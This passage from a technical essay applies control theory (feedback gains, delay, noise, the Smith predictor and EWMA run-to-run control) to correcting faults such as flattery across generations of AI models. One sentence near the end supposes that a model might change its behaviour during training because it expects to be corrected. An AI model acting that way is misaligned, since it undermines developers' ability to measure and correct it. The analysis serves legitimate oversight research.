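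| Treatment of the sum | Gen. 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add every error | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4.8 | −4.2 |
| Leave out errors beyond the limit | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Back-calculate | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both remedies require the developers to know how much correction they actually applied, not just how much they asked for. The same problem can arise without any hard limit. If a team records a fault for several generations without correcting it, a correction based on the recorded total will be far too large. If training could not deliver at least 2 points of correction, changing how the sum is handled would not help, because the bias would exceed the correction.

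### Derivative action

Many controllers have a third term, proportional to how fast the error is changing. In a line of models it would be g × (e(n) − e(n−1)), where g sets the term's strength. If the error is falling quickly, this term is negative and reduces the correction before the model reaches the target. *PID Control* interprets it as correcting a forecast of the error, made by extending the error's current trend. Engineers call all three terms together PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative.

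Derivative action damps overshoot in systems that respond late to a correction. It doesn't help in the example, where every correction takes full effect in the next generation. With g = 0.2, it slightly increases the overshoot, from −1.63 to −1.71. But suppose a line has a steady error of 10 with no renewed bias, and developers correct each model using test results that are one generation old. With a gain of one half and no sum, the errors run 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5. Adding the derivative term reduces the overshoot, and the errors run 10, 5, 0, −1.5, −0.5 before a small swing to 0.6.

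A disadvantage of the derivative term is that it amplifies noise. The difference between two test scores contains the random errors of both. If those errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference is typically √2 times the error in one score. The real change between generations may be much smaller than that. If flattery falls by half a point while each test is uncertain by a point, the derivative term mostly reflects chance. *PID Control* shows that differentiating a continuous signal multiplies the ratio of noise to signal by the ratio of the noise's frequency to the signal's. For example, noise that is 1% of the signal's size but has 100 times its frequency becomes as large as the signal.

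This is one reason engineers use derivative action sparingly. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 Chinese boiler-turbine units, in which 94.4% of the controllers combined proportional and accumulated correction and only 3.7% also had a derivative term. AI developers would have even less reason to rely on derivative action, because they have only a few generations to compare and their tests are noisy.

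### When the bias keeps growing

Accumulated correction removes a constant bias completely, but not one that grows. If the bias rises by c per generation, the correction must rise by c per generation to keep up. The sum produces that rise only if each generation adds an error to it, and the error settles where h × e = c, at

steady-state error = c / h

When the bias rises steadily, accumulated correction eventually leaves a constant error. This is much better than proportional correction, under which the error would grow without limit. If the bias starts at 2 and rises by half a point per generation, the errors in the example are 10, 5, 2, 0.6, 0.28, 0.56, 1.09 and 1.64, and they eventually settle at 2.5.

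Removing this error too takes a second sum, which adds up the values of the first. Schmidt's lecture slides, *Control System Design*, show that the controller needs two accumulating stages to cancel a steadily growing disturbance, and that accumulation in the process itself doesn't count towards them. This follows from the internal model principle, because a single sum stays constant when the error is zero and so can't match a steady rise. The extra stage makes overshoot worse. *Stacking Integrators Without Sacrificing the Overshoot in Reset Control Systems* (2021) describes excessive overshoot as the known drawback of stacking accumulating stages in a linear controller, and uses resetting to avoid it.

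A bias that grew without bound would require a correction that did the same. The correction would eventually reach any limit on what training can deliver, and more sums would then only add to the windup.

### Accumulated correction in practice

For a developer, accumulated correction would mean keeping a record of each fault across generations. The record would hold the running total of the measured errors, and the effort against a fault, such as the amount of training text that shows honest disagreement, would depend on this total as well as on the latest score. A team that looks only at the latest score responds to a 4-point error in the same way whether it has just appeared or has persisted for ten generations. With a running total, the pressure rises until the error is gone. (A Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight that some training methods keep raising while a model violates a constraint,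 works in the same way.)

The effort must then stay at the level it has reached, even after the models pass the flattery test, because it offsets the renewed bias.

The record also has to count errors in both directions. Lists of known faults tend to contain complaints about what a model does too much, and developers may have no entry for a correction that went too far. If the example's record counted only positive errors, the total would rise to 16.5 and stay there. It would contribute 3.3 points of correction against a bias of 2, and the models would be permanently 2.6 points too disagreeable.

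Incomplete records have a milder effect. If a tenth of the old total were lost at each generation, as might happen when staff leave or developers retire old tests, the total would shrink unless some error remained to replenish it. In the example, that error would be 0.8 points, a fifth of what proportional correction leaves. Even a perfect record only brings the measured error to zero, so it can't remove a constant bias in the test.

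## Theory: delay limits how strong a correction can be

The limits on k and h so far assume that developers test each model in time to correct its immediate successor. When the results come too late for that, the error under proportional correction and exact measurement follows

e(n+1) = e(n) + b − k × e(n−d)

where d is the age of the measurement in generations. An old measurement leaves out the effect of the last d corrections, so developers can keep correcting an error that has already gone.

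### How a late correction overshoots

Suppose several models in a row have scored 10 points too high on the flattery test, training adds no new bias, and the developers start correcting with a gain of 0.8. Without delay, the error falls from 10 points to 2, then to 0.4. With a delay of two generations, the same gain produces these errors:

| Model in training | Test result available | Correction | Error of the new model |
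|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. 1 | 10 (gen. −2) | 8 | 2 |
| Gen. 2 | 10 (gen. −1) | 8 | −6 |
| Gen. 3 | 10 (gen. 0) | 8 | −14 |
| Gen. 4 | 2 (gen. 1) | 1.6 | −15.6 |
| Gen. 5 | −6 (gen. 2) | −4.8 | −10.8 |
| Gen. 6 | −14 (gen. 3) | −11.2 | 0.4 |
| Gen. 7 | −15.6 (gen. 4) | −12.5 | 12.9 |
| Gen. 8 | −10.8 (gen. 5) | −8.6 | 21.5 |

The first correction is the right size, but the developers apply it twice more because their test results still come from models trained before the correction began. When they train generation 4, they see the effect of the first correction, but the score is still slightly positive, so they push the error down a little further. They don't start to reverse course until generation 5. Generation 6 is almost exactly on target, but the developers can't know this because their latest result is −15.6, from generation 4. They therefore make the next model 12.9 points too agreeable.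 The swings keep growing, to 21.5 and then to −32.

### Two limits on the gain

A constant bias moves the resting value but doesn't affect stability, so the limits follow from the equation with b = 0. Its solutions are built from powers r^n, as they were for accumulated correction, and r must satisfy

r^d × (1 − r) = k

The loop is stable if every root, real or complex, is smaller than 1 in size. When k is tiny, one root lies just below 1 and the rest lie near 0. As k increases, the roots eventually move outwards, and the loop loses stability when the first of them reaches size 1. A root of size 1 turns through some angle θ at each generation. For such a root, 1 − r has size 2 sin(θ/2) and angle θ/2 − π/2, while r^d has size 1 and angle dθ. Their product is k, a positive real number, so the angles must cancel. The smallest solution is θ = π/(2d+1), and the sizes then give k = 2 sin(θ/2).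 The loop is therefore stable for positive gains that satisfy

k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

*The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the same limit in the form 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)) and credits earlier work, including *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976). *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the sine form for neural network training. It also shows that once a root leaves the stable region as the gain rises, it never returns, so raising the gain further cannot restore stability.

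The angle θ also gives the period of the swings, which is 4d + 2 generations at the limit. With a delay of one generation and a gain of 1, for example, the errors run 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on forever.

A stricter limit applies if the error is to approach its resting value without oscillating. That requires a positive real root. Between r = 0 and r = 1, the expression r^d × (1 − r) rises from zero to a single peak at r = d/(d+1) and falls back to zero. The height of the peak is

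d^d / (d+1)^(d+1)

If k is above this threshold, there is no positive root and the error keeps crossing its resting value. *Sharp conditions for the oscillation of delay difference equations* (Ladas, Philos and Sficas, 1989) proved that the threshold is exact. A line that starts from a standing error never overshoots when k is below it.

| Delay d | Stable for k below | No oscillation for k up to | Smallest settled error without oscillation | Settled error at the stability limit |
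|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | b | 0.5b |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4b | b |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 6.75b | 1.62b |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 | 9.5b | 2.25b |
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.082 | 12.2b | 2.88b |

The first generation of delay lowers the limits on gain more than any later one. It halves the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, and it cuts the highest gain that avoids oscillation to a quarter of its value without delay.

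At the boundary for d = 1, with no bias, a standing error of 10 falls to 7.5, 5, 3.13, 1.88 and then 1.09. The ratios of successive errors are 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, 3/5 and 7/12, and they keep falling towards 1/2. *Iterative oscillation tests for difference equations with several non-monotone arguments* (2016) derives the same fractions as successive bounds on how an error can decline in this case.

### Delay and the steady-state error

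For a given gain k, the steady-state error is b/k whatever the delay, because old and new measurements are equal once the loop has settled. But delay lowers the highest usable gain, which raises the smallest error that developers can reach.

Dividing b by the oscillation limit gives the fourth column of the table. With the example's bias of 2 points, the lowest level of flattery that proportional correction can reach without oscillating is 2 points when there is no delay, 8 points when the measurement is one generation old, and 13.5 points when it is two generations old. Each further generation of delay adds about 2.7b.

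Developers who tolerate some oscillation can use a higher gain and leave a smaller error. Suppose that a gain of 0.2 has held the flattery score at 10, and they raise it to 0.5 with a delay of one generation. The errors run 10, 7, 4, 2.5, 2.5, 3.25, 4, 4.38 and eventually settle at 4. They dip below 4 along the way but stay above zero because the bias keeps pushing them up. If the bias then disappeared, the same gain would overshoot the target. The last column of the table gives the gain at which the oscillations no longer die out.

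### Gains that vary

No developer applies exactly the same gain every time. Most research on varying gain comes from population biology. *Global stability in discrete population models with delayed-density dependence* (Liz, Tkachenko and Trofimchuk, 2006) studies populations whose growth depends on how crowded they were several generations earlier. Near its equilibrium, such a population follows the delay equation above, with crowding acting as the correction.

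Deviations provably die out if the gains of any d + 1 consecutive generations add up to less than 3/2, provided the response always opposes the deviation and doesn't fade away. The gains may change from one generation to the next. Each response may draw on any of the last d + 1 generations, so the delay can vary as long as it never exceeds d. A constant gain is therefore safe if it is below 3/(2(d + 1)). For a delay of two generations, this bound is 0.5, compared with the exact limit of 0.618.

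The error can oscillate even when the average gain is below the threshold. *A Survey on the Oscillation of Solutions*, by Kikina and Stavroulakis, describes a 1990 conjecture that keeping the average gain over d generations at or below the threshold would prevent oscillation, and a 1994 counterexample that refuted it. A result in the survey shows that occasional strong corrections can cause oscillation when d = 1. If the gain is usually 0.2 but rises to 0.55 in every tenth generation, the long-run average is 0.235, below the threshold of 0.25, yet the error keeps changing sign, though the overshoot is small. Keeping every individual gain below the threshold allows an approach without oscillation.

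### The same equation inside training

Researchers have measured this effect within a single training run, but not across AI generations. Engineers sometimes split a neural network into stages on different chips and run all the stages at once. An update to the weights may then depend on weights that are several steps old. Yang and colleagues' equation for the simplest model of such training is the same as the one above. The error is a weight's distance from its best value, and the gain is the step size times the curvature of the loss (the quantity that training reduces).

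In a simulation with a gain of 0.2, training diverged at a delay of ten steps, for which the formula gives a maximum gain of about 0.15. A linear regression with 12 variables diverged along the boundary that the formula predicted. ResNet50, an image-recognition network, also diverged under standard settings when split into 1,712 stages, although the same settings work well without delay. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the largest safe step still shrank in proportion to the delay.

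These experiments support the mathematics in systems far more complicated than the equation, though not the assumption about how successors inherit values.

### Accumulated correction under delay

If the latest available measurement is d generations old, the running sum of errors is equally out of date. The correction becomes

u(n) = k × e(n−d) + h × z(n−d)

Subtracting the equations for two successive generations, as before, leads to

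r^d × (r − 1)² + (k + h) × r − k = 0

For a delay of one generation, the standard test for a cubic gives the limits

0 < k < 1 and 0 < h < k × (1 − k)

Without delay, a gain of one half allows any h below 3. At the same gain, h must stay below 0.25 with a delay of one generation and below about 0.06 with a delay of two. With a delay of three, a gain of one half is unstable even without the sum. Even with the best gain for each delay, the largest possible h is only 0.25, 0.089 and 0.045 for delays of one, two and three generations.

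The earlier example, with k = 0.5 and h = 0.2, had a worst overshoot of −1.63. Suppose again that a weak gain has held the score at 10 with a bias of 2, and that the developers switch to these settings with an empty sum. With a delay of one generation, the errors are 10, 5, −2, −7.5, −9.1, −6.5, −1.2, 4.1, 6.9. They eventually settle at zero, but generation 4 is almost as far off as the model the developers set out to correct. With a delay of two generations, the error reaches −22 and then 48, and the swings keep growing.

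Other feedback loops behave similarly. *An LMI Based Stability Margin Analysis for Active PV Power Control* (2018) finds that controllers regulating solar power on an electricity grid tolerate longer communication delays when both gains are lower. For one pair of gains, the calculated limit was 0.156 seconds, but the simulation became unstable beyond 0.144 seconds. A developer would be wise to leave a margin below a calculated limit.

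Accumulated correction still helps under delay. With a delay of one generation, k = 0.3 and h = 0.037, the errors are 10, 8.6, 6.9, 5.2, 3.9, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 and continue towards zero. Proportional correction alone would have to settle at an error of 8 points to avoid oscillating. Delay therefore makes accumulated correction more valuable, because it removes a larger error, but also leaves much less room for setting it too high.

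### Faster succession raises the delay

The delay d is measured in generations, but reviews take calendar time, so d is the lag between finishing a model and being able to act on its test results, divided by the time between generations and rounded down.

Suppose the lag is seven months and a developer keeps its gain at 0.8. If a new generation begins training every year, d is 0 and errors die out quickly. If one begins every six months, d is 1 and the errors swing back and forth, dying out slowly. If one begins every three months, d is 2 and the swings grow, even though the reviewers are no slower than before. With monthly generations, d would be 7 and the gain would have to stay below 0.21 for errors to die out.

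The source of the bias determines whether faster succession also raises the settled error. If raters with a fixed preference for agreement add 2 points of bias in every round, however short, the smallest error without oscillation grows with d as in the table. But if half as much training adds half as much bias, the effects of the smaller bias and the larger d nearly cancel. With a lag of 6 months, generations every 6, 3 and 1.5 months would have biases of 2, 1 and 0.5 points, and the smallest settled errors would be 8, 6.75 and 6.1 points. Developers would still have to lower the gain each time the pace increased to avoid oscillation.

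### Lowering the gain

The simplest remedy is a lower gain, which requires only a rough estimate of d. However, lowering the gain increases the steady-state error and slows the response. With a delay of two generations and a gain of 0.148, a one-off error of 10 points takes nine generations to fall below 1 point, compared with two generations for a gain of 0.8 without delay.

Yang and colleagues tested this remedy. They divided the step size by the delay early in training and gradually removed this reduction later, once the usual schedule had made the steps small. A translation model trained with delay and no adjustment scored at most 1 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With the adjustment it scored 34.1, close to the 34.5 it scored when trained without delay, though it needed about twice as many passes through the data.

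### Predicting the current error

Developers can also work out what the old measurement leaves out. They know which corrections they have applied since the tested model, so they can subtract them:

estimated e(n) = e(n−d) − (the last d corrections)

Developers can allow for the delay by subtracting corrections they have already made but that the test doesn't yet show, much as a bather remembers that the tap has moved and the water hasn't had time to respond. Control engineers call this method the Smith predictor, after O. J. M. Smith, who introduced it in 1957. In the example with a delay of two generations and a gain of 0.8, the developers correct by 8 points for generation 1. For generation 2, the test still shows an error of 10, but they subtract the 8 points already applied and use the gain on the remaining 2, which gives a correction of 1.6. The errors are 10, 2 and 0.4, the same as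 they would be without a delay.

With an accurate model of the process, the stability limit on the gain returns to 2 for any delay. But this form of the estimate omits the bias added since the last test, d × b, so the error settles at b/k + d × b. At a gain of 1, the error is 2b, 3b and 4b for delays of one, two and three generations. This is half the error left by using a lower gain instead when the delay is one generation, and less than half when the delay is longer.

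Adding accumulated correction to the predictor brings the estimated error to zero but still leaves a true error of d × b. *Simple control method for integrating processes with long deadtime* reports this offset for processes that accumulate their inputs, as the inheritance equation does, and proposes a modified design. Watanabe and Ito (1983), in *Disturbance Rejection of Smith Predictor Control System*, also add a compensator to the original predictor because the predictor responds poorly to disturbances.

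Developers can correct for this in a line of models by comparing each prediction with the test result when it arrives. If the prediction is otherwise right, the measured error exceeds it by d × b. Developers can divide the excess by d to estimate the bias, then include it in later predictions and corrections. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* describes a similar comparison of the actual output with a delayed prediction, using a filter to pick out slow disturbances.

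All of this depends on knowing how the process responds and how long the delay is. Suppose the gain is 1, the delay is two generations, and corrections are 50% stronger than the developers believe. The first correction takes the error from 10 to −5. The predicted error is zero, so the next two models stay at −5 until a test reveals the mistake. The error then changes to 2.5 and continues to shrink.

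A mistake about the delay can be worse. If the developers think their tests are one generation old when they are really two, they subtract one correction too few. With a gain of 1, the errors run 10, 0, 0, −10, 0, −10, 10, −10, 20 and keep growing. With a gain of one half, the errors would still shrink toward zero despite the same mistake. The predictor also relies on successors inheriting errors in full.

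### Derivative action

A derivative term, which responds to the change between the two latest test results, is a cruder form of prediction. It reduced the overshoot in the earlier example with a delay of one generation, but it hardly extends the range of usable gains. For d = 1, adding a derivative term of strength g lowers the stability limit to 1 − g². For d = 2, the best choice of g raises the limit only from 0.618 to about 0.63.

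A derivative term offers a small benefit to developers who want no oscillation. With d = 1 and g = 1/27, the highest gain that avoids oscillation rises from 0.25 to 0.296, and the settled error falls from 4b to about 3.4b. The error can't fall to zero, because a derivative term contributes nothing once the error stops changing. Kadam (2017), in *Disturbance Observer based Control of Integrating Processes with Dead-Time using PD controller*, addresses this limitation in controllers that combine proportional and derivative terms by adding a separate estimate of the disturbance.

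### Waiting for the measurement

Developers can remove the delay by testing each generation before training the next, as Millidge suggests in proposing a pause after each round. A gain of 1 then causes no oscillation, and the error settles at b. Waiting slows development, so a developer with a seven-month review lag could not start a new generation every three months.

Developers can keep training new models but apply a correction only once every d + 1 generations, so that each correction responds to a test that already reflects the previous one. With a delay of one generation, a gain of 1, a bias of 2 and an initial error of 10, the errors run 10, 2, 4, 4, 6, 4, 6 and then continue to alternate between 4 and 6. These are smaller than the 8-point error that remains when developers correct every generation with a gain low enough to avoid oscillation. The method also requires no model of the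 process. However, the error grows by b in each generation that receives no correction.

The training experiments give some idea of how much hardware time is lost by avoiding delay. GPipe, which avoids delay by letting chips sit idle between updates, kept only 17% of the hardware busy on one of the translation tasks. Yang and colleagues' method, which allows delay, kept all of it busy but scored 0.4 BLEU points lower. When they trained without delay for the first ten passes through the data and then allowed it, the gap disappeared and average hardware use fell to 55%.

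## Choosing the gain under noise and uncertain effects

The stability limits assume exact measurement, but test scores include random error, and a correction based on a score carries that error into the next model. Noise can therefore make a strong correction harmful even when the loop is stable.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, aiming for a target, and may move the funnel between drops. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes the rules from Deming's 1986 book. The first rule is to leave the funnel aimed at the target, and the second is to move it after each drop by the full size of the miss, in the opposite direction.

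The second rule corrects for the full miss each time, which doubles the variance of a process that was already on target. If a marble rolls 3 cm to the right of a well-aimed funnel, the operator moves the funnel 3 cm to the left, and the next marble scatters around a point 3 cm off target. Each miss therefore equals the new marble's scatter minus the previous marble's, and because the two are independent, their variances add. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* reports that in a classroom version with a catapult, the distances varied most when volunteers adjusted their aim as they saw fit.

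The same thing can happen to a line of models. Suppose every model would be exactly on target without correction, and the flattery test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If developers correct each score in full, they give the models real errors that are typically 3 points in size. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 3 points to about 4.2, because the variance doubles, as it did with the funnel.

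But values may move on their own, unlike a funnel, which stays where the operator leaves it. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that active control can increase variance but points out that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, which have used active control with excellent results for decades. The right gain depends on how much the process moves on its own.

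### The variance formula

Let training add a random change w(n) to each generation, with an average of zero and a variance of W, and let the test have noise v(n) with a variance of V. Leaving out renewed bias and delay for now, proportional correction gives

e(n+1) = e(n) + w(n) − k × (e(n) + v(n))

If P is the variance of the error, then (1 − k)² × P of it carries over to the next generation. Training adds W, and the correction adds k² × V. Once the loop has settled, P no longer changes, so P = (1 − k)² × P + W + k² × V, which rearranges to

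P = (W + k²V) / (k(2 − k))

The part that comes from W is smallest at a gain of 1, while the part that comes from V keeps growing with the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + qk − q = 0, where q = W/V, and the best gain is the positive solution:

k = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

| q = W/V | Best gain | Error variance at best gain | At k = 0.2 | At k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.37V | 0.39V | 1.1V |
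| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62V | 2.89V | 2V |
| 10 | 0.92 | 10.9V | 27.9V | 11V |

Strong correction is best when values change a lot between generations and the test is good. If values barely change and the test is poor, a surprising score is mostly luck, and correcting strongly for it mainly adds noise to the next model. When values don't change between generations except through correction (W = 0), as with the funnel, the best gain is zero once the line is on target.

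The best gain k also equals P / (P + V), the share of the variance in test scores that comes from real error. Engineers call it the steady-state Kalman gain. If that share is 62%, the best guess is that a model with a score of 10 is 6.2 points off, so the developers should correct by 6.2. If the noise is normally distributed and successors inherit errors in full, no rule that also uses older scores does better.

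Developers can raise the best gain by testing more. If a model flatters users in a fifth of its answers, a test with 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and one with 1,600 questions has a standard deviation of 1. Let training shift the true rate by a typical 2 points per generation. With the short test, q is 0.25, the best gain is 0.39 and the typical error is 3.2 points. With the long test, q is 4, the best gain is 0.83 and the typical error falls to 2.2. (Reusing the same questions for every generation would turn some of the luck into a constant measurement bias, which averaging across generations can't remove.)

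Nobody has published W or V for a line of models, but a rough estimate would be enough. If the true q is 1 and developers misjudge it by a factor of four in either direction, they choose a gain of 0.39 or 0.83 instead of 0.62. The error variance is then at most 13% above its minimum.

### Noise together with a renewed bias

A renewed bias favours a higher gain, because it leaves a steady-state error of b/k. The average squared error is then

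(b/k)² + (W + k²V) / (k(2 − k))

The best gain is exactly 1 when the bias b equals the standard deviation of the test noise, whatever the value of W. The best gain is above 1 for a larger bias and below 1 for a smaller one. With b = 2, V = 4 and W = 1, a gain of 1 leaves a typical error of 3 points. A gain of 0.39, which would be best without the bias, leaves a typical error of 5.4 points, nearly all of it from the bias.

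If the developers knew the bias and subtracted it, they could use the gain of 0.39 and reduce the typical error to 1.6 points. Treating the bias and the noise separately is therefore better than looking for one gain that suits both.

Accumulated correction can remove the bias without an estimate, but it sums the noise along with the errors. At a gain of one half, test noise alone causes an error variance of 0.33V. Adding accumulated correction with h = 0.08 raises this to 0.48V, and h = 0.2 raises it to 0.71V. A noisy test is another reason to keep h small, besides overshoot and delay.

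### Uncertain effects

Even with a perfect test, developers can't be sure what a correction will do. The same batch of training examples might remove 5 points of flattery from one model and 15 from the next. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this problem for an economic policy-maker who wants to bring some quantity to a target with an instrument whose effect is known only on average. He found that it is better to take a smaller action than the one that would hit the target on average.

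To see why, let a planned correction u actually remove f × u, where f averages 1 and has a variance of σ². The average squared error that remains is

(e − u)² + σ²u²

The first term is the part of the error that the developers deliberately leave, and the second comes from the unpredictable effect, which grows with the size of the correction. The sum is smallest at

u = e / (1 + σ²)

so the best gain is 1 / (1 + σ²). For an error of 10 points and a σ of 0.5, the best correction is 8 points. It leaves 2 points on average and a spread of 4, so the average squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. A full correction of 10 leaves nothing on average but has a spread of 5, and the average squared error is 25.

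*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) contrasts uncertainty about a policy's effects with uncertainty about the economic outlook, where a policy-maker should act as if the best forecast were certain. Test noise is closer to uncertainty about the outlook. It lowers the gain because the best estimate of the error is smaller than the score, and an uncertain effect lowers the gain further.

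If f varies independently from one generation to the next, developers can combine both reductions in one formula. To find the best constant gain, they multiply W by 1 + σ², apply the formula for noise, and divide the result by 1 + σ². For q = 1 and σ = 0.5, the gain falls from 0.62 to 0.52. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* also extends Brainard's problem to repeated decisions and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal.

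An unknown but constant effect is easier to handle. If developers plan to remove 8 points and the next model's score drops by 12, they have some evidence that their corrections are 50% stronger than they thought. After several such comparisons, they can revise their estimate and raise the gain again.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger correction

Brainard's principle became popular with central bankers, who use interest rates to control inflation without knowing exactly how strongly inflation will respond. However, Reinhart (2003) notes in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* that a lot of later work shows the principle doesn't always hold. Dupraz and colleagues point out that Brainard's own paper already contained exceptions. For instance, if corrections tended to work best in the generations where training added the most error, a larger correction would offset some of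 the randomness.

The best-known exception concerns persistence, which is how much of today's inflation carries over into the next period. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty about persistence can make a stronger response optimal, whereas uncertainty about other parameters makes the optimal response weaker. In a line of models, the inherited share a corresponds to persistence. If a is uncertain, the next model's error is uncertain too, and more so when the present error is large, so removing more of the error now makes later errors more predictable.

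Pinkwart (2010) explains in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* that Söderström gets the stronger response only if the central bank cares about stable output as well as inflation. If it cares about inflation alone, the best response in Söderström's model is the same as under certainty. The equation for model errors gives a similar result. When correction is free, developers already remove all of the expected inherited error, so knowing less about a gives them no reason to remove more.

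Correction usually has drawbacks, such as making a model less helpful. Suppose developers want to minimise the sum of squared errors and squared corrections over all future generations, with equal weight on each. If a is exactly 1, the best gain is 0.62. If a averages 1 but varies between generations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best gain rises to 0.69. Developers hold back because of the drawbacks of correction, but holding back is more dangerous when inheritance is uncertain.

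Economists disagree about the single-goal case. Craine (1979) found that uncertain persistence calls for a more aggressive policy even with one goal. Pinkwart traces the disagreement to whether one assumes that persistence is independent of the shocks to inflation before or after subtracting the long-run averages. In general, Pinkwart finds, the uncertainty raises or lowers the interest rate that the bank sets when inflation is on target, depending on how persistence and the shocks vary together.

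Recent work on the euro area supports the stronger response. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, conclude that high uncertainty about wage, profit and price dynamics calls for raising interest rates earlier. *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence* finds only that a more aggressive response may be optimal, depending on the central bank's objective.

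Another group of economists plans for the worst case instead of the average. In their survey of this literature, Dupraz and colleagues report that such planning usually favours aggressive policy, but they also cite Barlevy (2011), who argues that the result depends more on the situations studied than on worst-case planning as such. The model of inherited error supports his argument. With b = 2, a gain of 0.5 holds the error at 4 points if a is 1. Developers who feared that a might be as high as 1.2 would need a gain of 0.7 to guarantee the same limit. But if they feared that corrections might be twice as strong as planned, they would have to keep the gain below 1 to be sure of stability, and at or below 0.5 to be sure that errors didn't alternate.

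Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2024) raise a different objection to caution in *A pitfall of cautiousness*. Firms that expect a central bank to respond weakly to inflation also expect higher inflation, so they raise their prices, and the bank then has to respond to those increases too. In the limiting case, the bank raises rates as much as a bolder bank would have, but inflation ends up further from its target. This happens only if someone anticipates the correction and adds to the error as a result. Raters who mildly prefer agreement don't do that, but a model that changed its behaviour during training because it expected to be corrected might. Brainard's formula would then no longer apply.

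Developers have reason to choose a lower gain if they are mainly unsure how a correction will work, and a higher one if they are mainly unsure whether a fault will grow if left alone, at least when correction has a downside. Africa and Mani found that some faults faded and others grew under the same training methods, which suggests that the persistence of faults is uncertain in AI models too.

### Batch-by-batch correction in chip factories

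Semiconductor manufacturing is the closest industrial parallel to correcting one model after another. A machine processes a batch of silicon wafers, for example by polishing them or depositing a film on them. Engineers can't adjust the process while it runs, so they measure the finished wafers and change the machine's settings for the next batch. They call this run-to-run control.

The usual method relies on an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), an average in which each older result counts for less by a constant factor. Wang and He, in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, give the equations. Let x be the machine setting, y the measured result and T the target. The engineers assume that y equals B × x plus an offset, where B is their estimate of the setting's effect. After each run they update their estimate A of the offset and choose the next setting:

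A(n) = ω × (y(n) − B × x(n)) + (1 − ω) × A(n−1)

x(n+1) = (T − A(n)) / B

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, determines how much the newest measurement counts. Substituting one equation into the other shows that the setting changes by −ω × (y(n) − T) / B after each run. The rule is therefore proportional correction, with a gain of

k = ω × (true effect / estimated effect)

Each batch of wafers is new, but the setting carries over from run to run, just as a successor inherits its predecessor's values.

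Ingolfsson and Sachs (1993), in *Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller*, analysed this method for processes that drift or wander. Wang and He restate the stability condition that the gain k must lie between 0 and 2, as it must for proportional correction without delay. Underestimating a setting's effect is the dangerous mistake, because engineers will then change the setting too much. In one of Wang and He's simulations, the true effect is 0.049 and the estimate is 0.011. With a weight of 0.6, the gain is 2.67 and the results swing more and more widely. A weight of 0.15 would reduce the gain to 0.67.

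Two other findings match the theory for AI models. If the process drifts by a constant amount per run, the results settle at a distance of drift/k from the target, the counterpart of b/k. If it doesn't drift, the variance of the results settles at 2V / (2 − k), where V is the variance of the random scatter in each run. At a gain of 1 this is 2V, as with Deming's funnel, but at a gain of 0.2 it is only 1.11V, so a weak correction adds little variance even when the process doesn't need one.

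Engineers use a double EWMA, which updates a second estimate as well, to remove the error that drift leaves. According to *Long run and transient analysis of a double exponentially weighted moving average* (1999), choosing its two weights means compromising between long-run variance and bias in the early runs. Developers face much the same choice when they set h.

Sometimes the effect of the setting, rather than the offset, drifts. Wang and He show that if the effect keeps growing, updating the offset can't stabilise the process at any weight, because the true gain eventually exceeds 2. Updating B, the estimate of the effect, instead keeps the process stable. If successive AI models became steadily more responsive to the same training, a developer who kept using an old estimate of the effect would have the same problem.

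#### Late and missing measurements

Chip factories also have to work with delay. *The stability and performance of the EWMA and double-EWMA run-to-run controllers* notes that production is almost always too fast for engineers to measure one batch before starting the next. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) describes measurements that are often slow or inconsistent and that operators sometimes skip. In one example of eight runs, two are never measured and one result takes five runs to arrive.

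The EWMA method copes better with delay than plain proportional correction because it compares each late result with the setting that produced it. This allows for the corrections made since, much as a Smith predictor does. If the estimate of the effect is exact, the loop is stable at any delay. If the estimate is too low, the loop can become unstable, and a longer delay reduces the error it can tolerate. By Ai and colleagues' equation, a loop with a weight of one half stays stable when the true effect is up to 4 times the estimate if results arrive at once, up to 3 times if they are one run late, and up to about 2.6 times if they are two runs late. The limit approaches 2 as the delay grows. Good and Qin, in *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay*, likewise attribute instability to the combination of delay and inaccurate process models.

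Ai and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling a missing result. One controller updates its estimate at every run with the latest available result, even if it has already used it, while the other updates only when a new result arrives. An AI developer without new test results has the same choice, and reusing the old score would give extra weight to any luck in it.

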